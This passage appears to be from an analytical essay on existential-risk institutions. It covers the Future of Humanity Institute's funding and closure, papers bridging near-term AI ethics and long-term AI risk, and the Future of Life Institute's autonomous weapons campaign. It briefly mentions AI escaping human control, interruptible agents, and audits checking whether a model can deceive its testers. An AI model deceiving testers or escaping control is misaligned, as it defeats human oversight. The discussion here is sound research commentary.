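CSER's donors could tie their gifts to the research they thought most important. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, by contrast, relied for much of its first decade partly on money tied to subjects that its staff thought less important. Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh described two constraints, funders' terms and academic standing, and the institute's history is a good test of both. He knew them first-hand, having managed the institute before he moved to Cambridge.

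Most of the evidence comes from insiders. Anders Sandberg (2024), who had worked at the institute since January 2006, warns in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough drew on interviews with former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty declined to talk to him and the university sent only a short statement, so the faculty's side is mostly missing.

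### ENHANCE and the forty papers

The founding money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who paid for a school of research institutes at Oxford. Sandberg puts the school's grants to the institute at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

The Future of Humanity Institute's first large project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement, or the use of technology to improve the abilities of healthy people. It ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team, which the institute shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or concentration. The team had to produce "deliverables" for the EU. According to Sandberg, the institute tried to do this while keeping "a protected space" for the questions its members really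 cared about.

Researchers have time for other work because a grant pays their salary for the whole year, while the outputs it requires may take only part of the year. During the ENHANCE years, the institute also held a workshop on copying brains into software, and in 2008 it organised a conference on global catastrophic risk and published a book on the subject. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building the field.

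One of the papers from around this time shows what the free time could produce. Physicists had calculated that particle accelerators were extremely unlikely to destroy the planet. Ord, Sandberg and their colleague Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that when a calculated probability is that small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

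To use invented numbers, suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. The same reasoning applies to any claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible, so the paper was useful well beyond physics.

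The EU paid for ENHANCE, but the staff wanted to do the research at the time, and it looks like a detour mainly in hindsight. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to an online group of transhumanists, people who want to improve human biology radically. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records that Bostrom named enhancement as one of three lines of work in a speech at the institute's founding. His article with Sandberg on cognitive enhancement had become the institute's most cited by 2011. The staff wound the subject down from about 2010, when they judged its likely impact minor next to AI and catastrophic risks. The academic debate had also settled into fixed positions by then.

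The rest of the output is stronger evidence of a constraint. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, and had 32 more journal papers in preparation. Divided among Bostrom and three researchers, that would be ten published journal papers each in under two years, so the count presumably includes work by associates. Sandberg concedes that "a fair amount" of this research, which he doesn't quantify further, may have served to fulfil grants, and that people worried about a lack of focus. Some of the work had no visible connection to the future of humanity. In August 2007, for example, the institute's Guy Kahane and his co-editors published a volume of essays on Wittgenstein.

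### Appointment panels and reviewers

Sandberg recalls that members felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible". Part of the pressure came from academic funders, who prefer research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, both of which the institute lacked when it began. The rest came from hiring, since faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and candidates had to impress people who might never have thought about human extinction.

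A panel like that tends to favour people already established in another subject, who then keep working on it. In a 2011 online discussion, one participant said it was hard to get academics to pursue an agenda other than their own. The participant guessed that the institute got one researcher as good as Sandberg or Ord for every two or three it hired, and said some hires had done essentially no work relevant to existential risk.

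Hiring remained difficult even with larger budgets. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career. He adds that these restrictions sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. The institute responded by offering two- or three-year contracts and extending only about 30% of them.

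Academic reviewers could also push the institute towards direct research. When AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, the institute's staff began publishing at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped to make the field credible. In 2016, for instance, Stuart Armstrong and researchers at Google DeepMind presented a paper on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. The staff needed to be rigorous to gain academic standing, but they didn't have to change the subject. The need to satisfy a discipline leads to indirect research only when the discipline isn't interested in the danger.

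### The funding trap

Sandberg illustrates the worry about focus with an unattributed quotation in his ninth footnote. Bostrom wrote it on the discussion site LessWrong, in a thread that Timelines Wiki dates to 9 June 2011. Another participant had doubted that much of an extra donation would go to research on AI risk, because only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be doing any. Bostrom answered that the institute's work was scattered because it lacked unrestricted funds. "We have to chase academic funding pots", he wrote, and this forced the staff to do less relevant work. He added that it would be unfortunate if private donors took that work as a reason not to give.

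The donor's mistake is to judge the next pound by the average pound. Suppose grants on fixed topics supply 80% of an institute's money and 30% of the research they buy concerns existential risk. Unrestricted gifts supply the other 20%, and 90% of what they buy is relevant. The relevant share of all its research is then

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42.$$

A donor who reads the list of publications may conclude that 42p of each pound they give will go to work on the main dangers, when 90p of an unrestricted pound would. If donors stay away and unrestricted money falls to 10% of the budget, the share of spending on that work drops to 36%, which gives the next donor more reason to hesitate.

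Bostrom was asking for money, and any unfocused organisation could offer the same excuse. A donor can check whether the excuse is true by finding out what the staff work on when they are free to choose.

Three years later, Nick Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded the institute's annual budget as about £700,000, with more than 80% coming from two large projects with industry and academic funders. Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher funded by a private donor, could work almost entirely on what they believed most important, and both worked largely on AI. The others could also largely work on what they believed most important, but were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". This supports Bostrom's comment, but suggests that the constraint was looser than he implied. Beckstead worked at the institute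 and warned readers that he might be biased towards easy questions.

The interview also shows how limited funds affected the institute's staffing. It had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough for seven weeks, and had recently drawn down its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. It had once found four highly qualified applicants for a post but could afford to hire only one. Open Philanthropy (2017) later made a similar point when explaining its first large grant to the institute, saying that about a year's unrestricted reserves would let it offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application.

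### Research for insurers

The institute's work with insurers was further from its interests than ENHANCE had been. It began with the Lighthill Risk Network, which research associate Peter Taylor started in the institute's first years to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurance and finance. A larger project followed in 2013 with Amlin, a reinsurance company (one that insures other insurers). Sandberg believes the Amlin project was the first collaboration between Oxford's philosophy department and industry.

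Insurers estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with complicated models, and many of them use the same few. Amlin had good reason to ask whether an error in a shared model could bring down many companies at once, much as shared mistakes had done to banks in 2007 and 2008. If five insurers each have a 5% chance of badly underestimating a certain hazard, the chance that all five do so together is about one in three million if their models are independent, but 5% if they all use the same one.

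The researchers studied how shared models create hidden correlations between companies, and how biased error-checking can distort a model. For example, if people look hard for mistakes only when a result surprises them, they miss the mistakes that produce results they expect. The researchers also examined bias among underwriters, who decide which risks to insure, and ways to make the industry's models more varied. In 2015 they completed a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk.

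Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. If it spread the money evenly over three years, each year's share was more than two-fifths of the institute's 2014 budget. The collaboration seems to have produced little data, since the reports Sandberg cites deal with how insurers use models and offer no new estimates of catastrophes. The institute's staff met people in the industry and spoke at insurance conferences, but Sandberg mentions no insurer in his account of the collaboration that then acted on pandemics or AI. He calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it to another Oxford group.

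The project also used the time of people who could have done direct research. Sandberg, Beckstead and Armstrong wrote its 2014 report, and the institute had hired Armstrong in 2011 to work on AI safety. Dasgupta's biodiversity review, by contrast, took almost none of CSER's researchers' time. Whether the project was worth doing depends on what the institute would have lost without Amlin's money. A researcher cost about £77,000 a year including travel, events and administration, so Amlin's £0.9 million would pay for nearly twelve years of one researcher's work. If the insurance research took up half of that time, Amlin was in effect also paying for about six years of other work. Nobody has published the real proportion. Ough notes that Sandberg, at least, found the project fascinating.

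### The move to AI

The institute turned to AI before it had much unrestricted money. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired Armstrong and Dewey over the next two years. In the same period the Martin School gave £1.2 million for a programme on the impacts of future technology. The programme's terms were broad enough that a conventional university funder could support work on AI.

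That programme had indirect results as well. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to study automation, and their estimate that computers might threaten 47% of jobs became famous. It also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of the institute's AI conferences.

The institute won large grants after *Superintelligence* was published. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given by 2016. The institute grew to around 40 staff and set up teams on AI governance and biosafety, along with a two-year programme for young researchers.

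Bostrom had said he would do most of this if he had unrestricted money, so his complaint in 2011 looks honest. But public interest in AI was rising at the same time, and some of the growth would probably have gone to AI whatever the funders' terms. The institute's researchers also did not restrict themselves to the main dangers once they had the choice. They wrote about why nobody has found extraterrestrial civilisations, and Sandberg wrote a paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into a heap of blueberries. The institute hired for curiosity, and curious people will do some indirect research even when no funder requires it.

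### Freezes and closure

By then the university limited the institute more than a lack of money did. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, getting it into the institute's account took 308 emails. Staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", the work of reading and writing that many emails. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at the institute and found a philanthropic funder willing to expand it. The expansion never happened, because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers and the university's rules made such a grant too hard to accept.

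In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but researchers left and the institute could not replace most of them. The AI governance team moved out of the university in 2021. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg advises anyone founding a similar institute that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than "big funding".

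In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

Sandberg's list of the institute's successes begins with its work on subjects years before they became fashionable. He also credits a team from varied disciplines and operations staff who understood the research. Among the failures, he says the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Its members misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take their messages, and they kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. These failures are closely related to the successes. For anyone building a similar institute, Sandberg recommends playing down credentials, mainstream acceptance and organisational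 politics, but warns against ignoring the politics of the surrounding institution.

### Whether conventional research would have saved it

Producing more research that philosophers valued might have helped the Future of Humanity Institute survive. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was ideas that could improve the world. Ough adds that this mismatch grew as the institute attracted money with fewer obligations. The restricted grants may therefore have had a benefit that nobody noticed at the time, since they made the staff produce work that philosophers valued. Ough also cites the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group in the same faculty, which he describes as less eccentric and more academically legible. It was still open when he wrote.

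Direct research may have done some harm. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because the institute had blurred the line between inquiry and activism. Their example was a proposal for a national institute for biological security, which they agreed with but thought did not belong in a university.

However, the institute never stopped producing conventional philosophy. Ord published in *Ethics* in 2015 and, with colleagues, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. He and two other philosophers also published an academic book on moral uncertainty in 2020, the year the freezes began. A few more papers like these would probably not have changed the faculty's mind.

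The specific complaints that Ough reports are mostly about administration. The university criticised staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone bought a SIM card for a guest and didn't cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had seen the relationship from inside, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and told Bostrom in a letter that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. By then the institute was also larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. These were management problems that no choice of research topic would have solved.

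The freezes had started more than two years before the scandal that other people blame for the closure. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted the apology as sincere, and he later reported being told that the email had played no part in the closure. The email can't have helped the institute's reputation, but relations may already have been poor. Reviewers had consulted another commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* about the institute's place in Oxford before the controversy, and that commenter said that relations were already "highly dysfunctional".

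The institute's best chance of protection was for Bostrom to give the faculty a few hours a week or for the institute to find a different home. The senior staff discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university altogether, but they stayed, partly because they valued the association with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

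## Research that joins present-day AI ethics to long-term AI risk

The Future of Humanity Institute had a poor relationship with the philosophy faculty that housed it. Some existential-risk researchers were more hopeful about an alliance with AI ethicists, who study the harm that AI systems already do. Between 2018 and 2021, they published several papers arguing that the two groups should cooperate. The main potential benefit of this indirect research was an alliance, so it is a good test of whether such work builds ties with other research communities.

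### Why the two groups fell out

AI ethicists study problems such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and the effects of automation on workers. For example, journalists found that software American courts have used to assess criminals was biased against black people. Existential-risk researchers who work on AI worry more that systems far more capable than people might escape human control. People usually call the first set of problems "near-term" and the second "long-term".

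*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls people focused on near-term AI "presentists" and those focused on long-term AI "futurists", and traces their dispute to the early decades of AI. Pioneers predicted that machines would soon think like people. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow tasks, and some avoided discussing human-level AI for fear of losing respectability. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warnings from celebrities revived the subject in the mid-2010s, and presentists reacted sharply. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that this "hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" of AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

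Baum points out that AI ethicists and futurists can both start from the belief that every life matters equally. This belief implies that racial bias is wrong, which leads ethicists to fight it. But if future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them, preventing extinction seems to matter more than any present injustice, so a futurist who follows this argument will neglect racial bias.

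Researchers concerned with long-term AI risk had more to gain from cooperation than those working on present-day ethics. Most AI researchers worked on near-term systems and officials preferred near-term problems, so an alliance offered the long-term group a larger audience. Laws on today's systems might also give lawyers and officials experience with AI before more dangerous systems arrived. Stix and Maas (2021) add in *Bridging the Gap* that public quarrels could lead policymakers to treat both groups as competing lobbies rather than experts.

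### Ways of closing the gap

Baum proposed instead to separate "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, from those who build it for its intellectual interest. Societalists could encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, push for policies that will remain useful, and do technical research that applies to both weak and powerful systems. His example of such research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on avoiding unintended harm, which was praised both by people focused on present-day AI and by people focused on long-term risk.

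Baum suggested that leading with near-term issues would often help, because AI researchers would accept them more easily. Some people who came to care about bias or self-driving cars might later think about future generations. The rest would still be involved when advanced AI became a near-term issue. AI has since improved so quickly that long-term problems look much less distant. However, Baum has little evidence that people who work on near-term problems move on to long-term ones. He relies mainly on an analogy with norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted.

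His realignment also leaves much of the original dispute unresolved, because two societalists can agree that society matters and still compete for the same grant or meeting with a minister.

In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side a more practical reason to listen to the other. Their short article in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argues that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that near-term researchers could benefit from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. Long-term researchers seem to gain more from this exchange, because an early law may settle which agency regulates AI for decades, while a forecast about superintelligence is of little use to someone fighting a biased welfare algorithm.

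Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Carina Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and CSER had recently taken on Jess Whittlestone in collaboration with another Cambridge centre. They found that writers used the labels to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another.

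| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased software in courts | Current | Immediate | Well documented | Serious for those affected |
| AI that changes norms about privacy | Current | Over decades | Partly speculative | Possibly very large |
| AI that escapes human control | Much more advanced | Possibly permanent | Disputed | Extreme |

The privacy example has no obvious place in the two-way split. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their work in this area, the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, and thought other researchers had neglected it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which came out of an internship at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, also belongs in this area.

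The labels can also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance.

Separating the four dimensions makes such disagreements easier to find but does not settle them. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the most extreme effects tend to be uncertain, and that this tension between extremity and certainty may be the main thing that divides the camps. People also disagree about whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations, whether the worst-off should come first, and how fast AI is improving. Only the question about speed has become much easier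 to answer since 2020.

### An audit law that both sides could support

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas thought that researchers working on present-day AI ethics and those working on long-term AI risk could cooperate without settling their dispute. Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas was at the Cambridge centre. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement makes sense if the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

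They support the case for unity with three episodes from other fields. In nanotechnology, a public feud in 2003 led to a caricature of the field and, they argue, a missed chance to influence policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on common standards for altering DNA. A group of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three chosen cases can't show how often unity works. The people involved in the two successes also shared many of their reasons as well as their goals, so these cases provide little evidence about alliances between people with different reasons.

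An audit law shows how such an agreement might work. Suppose a legislature is considering whether companies must let outside auditors examine an AI model before release. An ethicist wants the auditors to check whether the model treats some groups worse than others. A safety researcher wants them to check whether it can deceive its testers or help someone make a biological weapon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a similar difference in methods. Safety researchers rely on red-teaming, or attacking a model to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethicists audit systems for hidden bias.

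Both kinds of auditor need access to the model, independence from the company that made it and the power to delay a release. The two groups can ask for all of this in one bill without mentioning extinction or social justice. Roytburg and Miller add that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could help ethicists with their audits, so the groups could also share some tools.

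Whether the alliance is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the bill's chances. Let $S$ be the value to safety researchers of a law written for them alone and $p$ its chance of passing. Let $J$ be the value to them of the joint law, which gives auditors less time for each danger, and $q$ the chance that it passes. Safety researchers gain from the alliance if

$$qJ > pS.$$

In an invented example where $S$ is 10 and $p$ is 20%, their own law has an expected value of 2. A joint law worth 7 with a 40% chance of passing has an expected value of 2.8, so they should join. If the alliance raises the chance only to 25%, the joint law's expected value is 1.75 and they should campaign alone. The ethicists have to do the same calculation with their own values. Stix and Maas assume that a united community has much more influence, but nobody has measured $q$ and $p$ for AI policy.

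They acknowledge how these agreements can fail. People who have never discussed their reasons may not notice where their agreement stops. In this case, they could disagree about which models to audit, because a small program that sorts job applications can be very unfair without being dangerous to humanity. They could also disagree about what to publish. Job applicants have a good claim to see evidence of bias, but auditors should not publish instructions for making a pathogen that they extracted from a model.

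An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. A carelessly worded agreement may contain only a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. One of Baum's examples of durable policy, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", has the same problem. An audit bill avoids it only if it specifies who tests what and what happens when a model fails.

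### Doubts from the long-term side

In 2021, a reviewer who feared advanced AI and assessed AI-safety charities for donors every year criticised this alliance. The reviewer granted that near-term work might introduce people to larger dangers or create useful institutions, but thought many near-term worries were exaggerated or essentially political.

The first objection was that it is somewhat disingenuous to promote one concern mainly to draw people towards another. Baum's advice to lead with near-term issues is open to this objection. Researchers can answer it by being open about their motives, as Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend, or by working only on near-term problems that they think matter for existential risk.

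Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made that second kind of case in 2020. He scored research areas out of ten for how much they help to prevent existential catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave fairness 6 and accountability 8. He gave only 1 each to two subjects closer to conventional AI safety, learning human preferences and coping with unfamiliar conditions, partly because he expected companies to use progress on unfamiliar conditions to release more AI sooner. He also argued that putting all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say is unfair, so researchers who care about fairness may resist a reckless release. Someone who agrees with him can sincerely work on fairness as a way to reduce existential risk.

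The reviewer also feared that near-term causes would attract opportunists and weak arguments, and put off people who recognised the arguments as weak. For example, a writer who refutes a poor argument about unemployment may then dismiss precautions against AI altogether. This can happen, but research on fairness also includes hard technical work. Critch's list of valuable papers includes one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan on a conflict between reasonable definitions of a fair risk score.

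A test for reoffending can illustrate a related conflict. Suppose the test is used on two groups of 100 people, and 50 people reoffend in one group and 20 in the other. In each group, the test catches 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. The results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
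| Others flagged by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Harmless people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged, although the test is equally good for both groups by the other two measures. Better programming can't remove this conflict unless the test becomes perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Anyone who wants a powerful AI system to respect human values will face similar conflicts between those values, so this research is more relevant to long-term safety than its subject suggests.

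The reviewer's third objection was that many near-term policy proposals would do harm. One example was privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the reviewer thought had made it harder to track the pandemic. Stix and Maas can reply that they want agreement on selected policies, so a safety researcher could support audits and oppose a privacy rule. But political allies usually expect favours in return, so a safety researcher who wants ethicists to support an audit bill may have to keep quiet about a privacy bill.

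The reviewer's last worry was that a company asked about losing control of AI can reply that it takes AI ethics very seriously, and then describe its work on privacy. Critch's theory of "governance demands", meaning public pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid something, contains a good answer. A company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. When researchers find a way to make systems fairer, companies can no longer use that excuse about fairness, and the idea that outsiders may make demands of AI companies becomes more widely accepted.

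This works better for the general principle than for any particular danger. A company that has reduced bias in its hiring software has not shown that it can control a system more capable than its staff. The audit bill would need to test for the two problems separately, and not count a good result on one towards the other. Companies can also make empty gestures about safety. Roytburg and Miller mention the charge of "safetywashing", which critics make against researchers who use benchmark results as a stand-in for real safety.

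### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many ethicists also rejected the alliance. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, and leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher write that some ethicists were "outraged" by the attention to existential risk. They list Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji among the critics. In an editorial that year, *Nature*'s editors also asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debate handles such risks, counts them among those who want to push the subject aside.

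Critics mainly argue that concern about extinction distracts from the people AI already harms, many of them poor or from minorities, whose problems have to wait. This reverses the complaint about the Cambridge centre's biodiversity review. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the argument to poorer countries. It warns that wealthy people's fears about the future can attract investment to the digital economy while the people it harms now go unnoticed.

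*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and fast development then made more people worry about extinction. More investment also need not reduce efforts to address current harms. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

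Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

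The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, first experiment | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
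| Capability, third experiment | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact, second experiment | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce a difference this large, and the adjustment accounts for Hoes and Gilardi's many comparisons. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall disappeared in the larger third experiment. In all groups, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

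This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. But participants could give every danger a high rating, while funders and parliaments have limited money and time and must choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as human, makes much the same point and says that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which were the critics' main concerns.

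### Signs of joint work

The bridging papers reached some ethicists. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, a digest for that community, summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and called the division artificial and "often a sore and contentious point". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarised Stix and Maas's paper and repeated their warning that the chance to cooperate might not last. These summaries show that someone read the papers with sympathy, but not that anyone began a joint project as a result.

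Roytburg and Miller have the best data on collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and selected 6,442, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords followed by a check with a language model. About 45% had only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1% were within one field. If researchers in two groups of roughly equal size paired at random, about half of collaborations would be within one field.

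The 83.1% needs some care, because Roytburg and Miller class 51% of these authors as "mixed", meaning that their papers contain keywords from both lists. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethicists' are with other ethicists. Suppose safety researchers have 735 collaborations among themselves and 265 with ethicists. For those 265 to make up the remaining 31.8% of the ethicists' collaborations, the ethicists must have 568 among themselves. The share within one field is then

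$$\frac{735 + 568}{735 + 568 + 265} = 83.1\%.$$

This matches the published figure exactly, with no separate category for mixed authors. The calculation either leaves them out or assigns each to one side, and both methods hide people who do both kinds of work. The 51% is probably too high, however, because one stray keyword can get an author counted as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The share of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist who are connected within five steps is better evidence of separation. It is 16.9%, modestly below the 21.5% found with shuffled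 labels.

The study can't show whether the bridging papers helped, since it begins in 2020 and does not report how collaboration between the fields changed from year to year. Its "safety" papers also include many that have nothing to do with extinction, because safety is a broad subject. The references of *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, range from work on aligning AI with human values to studies of aviation accidents and hospital care. A researcher who makes image recognition more reliable may count as a safety researcher without ever having thought about existential risk.

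Roytburg and Miller mention broad support for the 2023 call to pause AI research as common ground, but Sætra and Danaher's list shows that several prominent ethicists attacked the letter that made the call. Some of the same people have since worked on safety. Raji, for example, is on that list and co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting on openness and AI safety. Her co-authors include staff from Google DeepMind and from the AI Now Institute, which Prunkl and Whittlestone had placed firmly at the near-term end of their map. The participants had written about AI from very different positions, though few came from existential-risk organisations. The bridging papers may have made such meetings a little easier, but large language models probably did more, because they gave both groups the same systems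 to study.

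## The Future of Life Institute and autonomous weapons as practice for larger problems

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Its main concern is AI far more capable than today's, but since 2015 it has also campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It hoped that working on this smaller problem would be practice for the larger one. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that organisations learn to deal with institutions by doing indirect work. The institute's campaign, which has lasted more than ten years, is a much better test of that claim than Dasgupta's biodiversity review.

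### What the institute hoped to practise

*FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) sets out the institute's reasons and describes the issue as "An Early Test for AI Arms Race Avoidance & Value Alignment". Jones argues that if governments cannot avoid an arms race in these weapons, it is very hard to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do. A treaty would also establish that people must keep control of decisions to kill. If governments give up that principle, it will be harder to insist on human responsibility when AI is used in courts or hospitals.

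The institute argued at greater length to effective altruists that governing these weapons was a "dry-run" for governing AGI. Both problems involve rival governments, military secrecy and machines that may behave unpredictably. The institute thought early success would be easiest with autonomous weapons, because most AI researchers opposed them and few companies yet had a stake in them.

Work on autonomous weapons could serve as practice in two ways. Governments might learn to make agreements about AI, and the institute's staff might learn how to influence governments. The institute mostly argued for the first, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about the second. The distinction matters because a campaign that fails to win a treaty can still train the people who ran it.

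The institute also thought the weapons were dangerous in themselves, since they might start or escalate a war between nuclear powers. Suppose that $N$ soldiers would die in a war, that machines could replace all of them, and that a nuclear war would kill $M$ people. If $p_h$ is the chance of escalation with human soldiers and $p_a$ the chance with autonomous weapons, the machines cause more expected deaths when

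$$p_a - p_h > \frac{N}{M}.$$

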